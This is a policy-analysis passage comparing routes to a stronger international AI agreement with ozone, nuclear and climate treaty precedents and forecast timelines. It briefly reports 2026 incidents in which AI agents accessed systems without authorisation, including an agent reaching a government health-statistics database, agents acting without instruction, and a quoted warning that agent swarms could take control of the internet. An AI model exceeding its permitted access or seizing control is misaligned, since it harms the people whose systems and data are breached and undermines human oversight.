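### The climate agreements

The UN's climate panel began work in 1988 and published its first report in 1990. In 1992, governments adopted a framework convention with no binding targets. Developed countries accepted binding cuts in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, but the United States never ratified it. The Paris Agreement of 2015 attracted nearly every country by letting each set its own target, and it has no penalties for missing one. By 2023, carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were about 60% higher than in 1990.

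The climate panel kept governments' attention on climate change and gave them a shared account of the science. Cheaper solar and wind power and a joint announcement of targets by the United States and China in November 2014 also made the Paris Agreement easier to accept. But no later agreement gave anyone the power to order a country to cut its emissions.

The UN's AI panel and dialogue resemble these arrangements more than the other two. Each has a scientific report that does not prescribe policy and a regular meeting that seeks general agreement. The members of the climate convention never agreed on voting rules, so they take nearly all important decisions by consensus, whereas a majority could tighten the Montreal Protocol. The Indian Express recounted how the UN's cybersecurity talks also grew from a small expert group into a forum for all member states and later a permanent mechanism.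 The talks produced no binding rules as they grew.

### Is there a comparable pressure on AI?

| Stronger agreement | Scare | Substitute technology | Agreement between great powers | Discovered violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Antarctic ozone hole | In development | Both superpowers joined | None |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Cuban Missile Crisis | None needed, since civilian use continued | Identical US and Soviet drafts | None |
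| Wider nuclear inspections, 1997 | Iraq's secret programme | None needed | Both backed the reform | Iraq |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | No single event | Cheaper solar and wind power | US–China announcement | None |
| AI, November 2026 | Agent incidents | None for general ability | Dialogue and incident channel | No rule to violate |

The agent incidents of 2026, including the one involving Hugging Face, are the closest thing AI has had to the ozone hole. On the day of the Security Council meeting in September, Australia's prime minister disclosed another, in which an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

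Governments reacted quickly, but mostly with voluntary measures. On 9 October the White House's Super Intelligence Force called on AI companies to disclose incidents immediately, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). A week later three American agencies published ten practices for responding when an AI agent takes significant actions without being told to. The practices are voluntary, but they cover training and evaluation, which the Council of Europe convention largely excludes.

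The incidents were also break-ins, a problem that governments already know how to handle. A leader could conclude that companies need better security without accepting that anyone should limit what those companies build. That conclusion was harder to draw from the Cuban Missile Crisis. A worse AI accident might persuade more governments, but it would be reckless to plan on one, because people may not survive the danger that exit plans address.

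### The legal routes

States could strengthen the current agreements or go around them.

#### Changing the Council of Europe convention

Any party may propose an amendment to the convention. The Committee of Ministers must approve it, and it takes effect only 30 days after every party has accepted it, so one party can block it indefinitely. A protocol would avoid this problem because it would bind only the states that ratified it. The convention's preamble allows for "further instruments to address specific issues", and its parties must consult periodically about possible additions.

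The Council of Europe has moved fast before. Scientists announced the birth of Dolly, the cloned sheep, in February 1997, and the Oviedo Convention on biomedicine opened for signature that April. A protocol banning human cloning followed in January 1998, though hardly anyone had money or power to gain from cloning people. The Council's anti-torture committee also inspects prisons and police stations across Europe under a 1987 treaty.

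An AI protocol could therefore include a ban and inspections, but it would still leave out national defence and probably China. The convention must also enter into force before its parties can begin their regular consultations.

#### A new mandate from the General Assembly

The General Assembly can give the panel or the dialogue new tasks by majority vote, but a committee vote in November 2026 showed how divided its members might be. The committee approved a Russian draft resolution on the two bodies by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The Russian news agency TASS reported 42 abstentions and said that China, India and Brazil voted in favour. The full Assembly was due to consider the text in December.

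According to the Russian news site CNews, the draft would affirm the UN's role in discussing civilian AI, and its sponsors also wanted to stop a few companies and states from monopolising the technology. The vote on the draft is a poor measure of support for controls, because Norway voted against it despite having just called for a new international institution. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural.

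The Assembly could also open treaty negotiations over the objections of major powers. It did so for nuclear weapons in December 2016. The following July, 122 states adopted a treaty banning them, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

A proposal in The Indian Express to give the panel and dialogue binding force would need such negotiations, because Assembly resolutions are only recommendations. The proposal would require independent tests above a compute threshold, advance notice of large training runs, a shared registry of serious incidents, and proof that developers can suspend a dangerous system.

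#### An order from the Security Council

The Security Council can act much faster. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, it ordered every state to block the financing of terrorism. In 2004 it required them all to adopt laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state groups. The Council could similarly order governments to require notice of frontier training runs, or to ban runs above a cap, without waiting for anyone to ratify a treaty.

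But no permanent member was trying to protect the groups those resolutions targeted. The leading AI developers are American and Chinese companies, and either government could veto an order that restricted them.

#### A separate treaty among a few states

A few governments can write a new treaty without anyone else's permission, and the Council of Europe convention lets its parties do so if the new treaty is consistent with the convention's purpose. In July 1963, after years of failed talks, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain took less than two weeks to finish the treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and it was in force by October.

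Finke examines a treaty on AI between China and the members of NATO. It would cap training compute and establish an organisation to work out when governments could safely raise the cap and to specify the conditions after a fixed period. This reverses the usual order, because the limits would come first and the expertise would develop while they are in force.

Finke pessimistically assumes that members could not halt each other's development, so they would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Members could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, compared with twelve in MIRI's draft. Finke reasons that they would have time to respond if an outsider began to catch up, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months.

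Easy withdrawal might persuade a cautious government to join. But a member that left with its chips intact would already have computing capacity that an outsider would need months to build. The arrangement would slow a race between members that mostly trusted each other, but it would protect them much less against a member preparing to break away.

### Do first steps help or distract?

Critics argue that weak agreements let governments take credit for progress without giving anything up. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) reports that the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the Council of Europe convention "expressive hard law", meaning that it is binding in form but for now works mainly as a signal. A government improves its reputation by signing, without having to change its laws.

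Diplomacy also takes time and people. Zambia abstained on the Russian draft because developing countries had no secured funding to take part meaningfully in the second UN dialogue. The UN has added another body, the AI for Good Global Commission, whose more than 40 members include heads of state and technology executives. According to Stokel-Walker, it cannot make rules. It follows the model of a 2010 broadband commission, and 2.2 billion people are still offline.

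The talks on autonomous weapons are the critics' best example. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that they ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to hold two more years of discussion, but no commitment to binding rules. Seven countries had proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook, but the forum decides by consensus. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained that states had agreed just to talk about the problem "for the 14th year".

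Defenders can reply that the strong agreement was never available. The United States would not have accepted inspectors even without the Council of Europe convention, and the military powers would not have given up autonomous weapons even without the Geneva talks. Weak agreements may also worry governments more than critics think. Portfolio suggests that some governments are slow to ratify the convention because its Conference of the Parties could gradually turn broad principles into common expectations. They would have less reason to hesitate if the convention were merely symbolic.

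This reply is convincing about what governments would otherwise have accepted, but less convincing about the public. A voter who hears that a binding AI treaty exists may stop asking for one. Any such loss of public pressure is hard to measure, and no one seems to have tried.

A more useful test of a weak agreement may be whether it makes the next step likely. The Vienna Convention came with a plan for negotiations on a specific gas, but the New Delhi declaration has no comparable plan. The UN dialogue is scheduled to agree on common understandings in 2027 but has no mandate to negotiate limits. The weapons talks show that a timetable is not enough when any country can block the result.

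### How long growth takes

The earlier agreements suggest these dates for a stronger AI agreement, counting from September 2024, when the Council of Europe convention opened for signature.

| Precedent | Years until the stronger agreement | Years until it was in force | Same pace for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna Convention to Montreal Protocol | 2.5 | 3.8 | Agreement in early 2027, in force in mid-2028 |
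| IAEA to Non-Proliferation Treaty | 11 | 12.6 | Agreement in 2035, in force in 2037 |
| IAEA to wider inspections | 40 | Varies by state | Agreement in 2064 |
| Climate convention to Kyoto Protocol | 5.5 | 12.7 | Agreement in 2030, in force in 2037 |
| Climate convention to Paris Agreement | 23.5 | 24.4 | Agreement in 2048, in force in 2049 |

In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI (2026) set a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. An AI agreement that moved as fast as the ozone treaties would enter into force about three months too late. It would probably take longer, because the ozone treaties had a substitute technology and a negotiation already under way, while nobody is yet negotiating limits on AI. Anja Kaspersen of the engineering association IEEE told Stokel-Walker that a treaty before the UN dialogue of 2027 would be "difficult".

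Companies may miss their targets, but Scher and colleagues think the step from an automated researcher to a superintelligence might take only months or a few years. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in September 2026 that, without more investment in safeguards, a swarm of agents could plausibly take control of the internet within six months to a year.

Other experts expect much more time. The Forecasting Research Institute (2026), in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, reported a median forecast of 2050 for artificial general intelligence, assuming it arrives this century. Its definition is demanding because it requires AI to outperform the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. On that schedule, all but the slowest of the nuclear and climate precedents would be fast enough, though the Paris Agreement would only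 just make it.

The long intervals in the table mostly reflect governments' unwillingness to agree. The test ban and the Security Council's orders show how quickly governments can act once they are willing. Under a slower forecast, they have more time to become willing, but they cannot safely use all of it, because as algorithms improve, a cap that inspectors could enforce in 2028 might be unenforceable by 2037.
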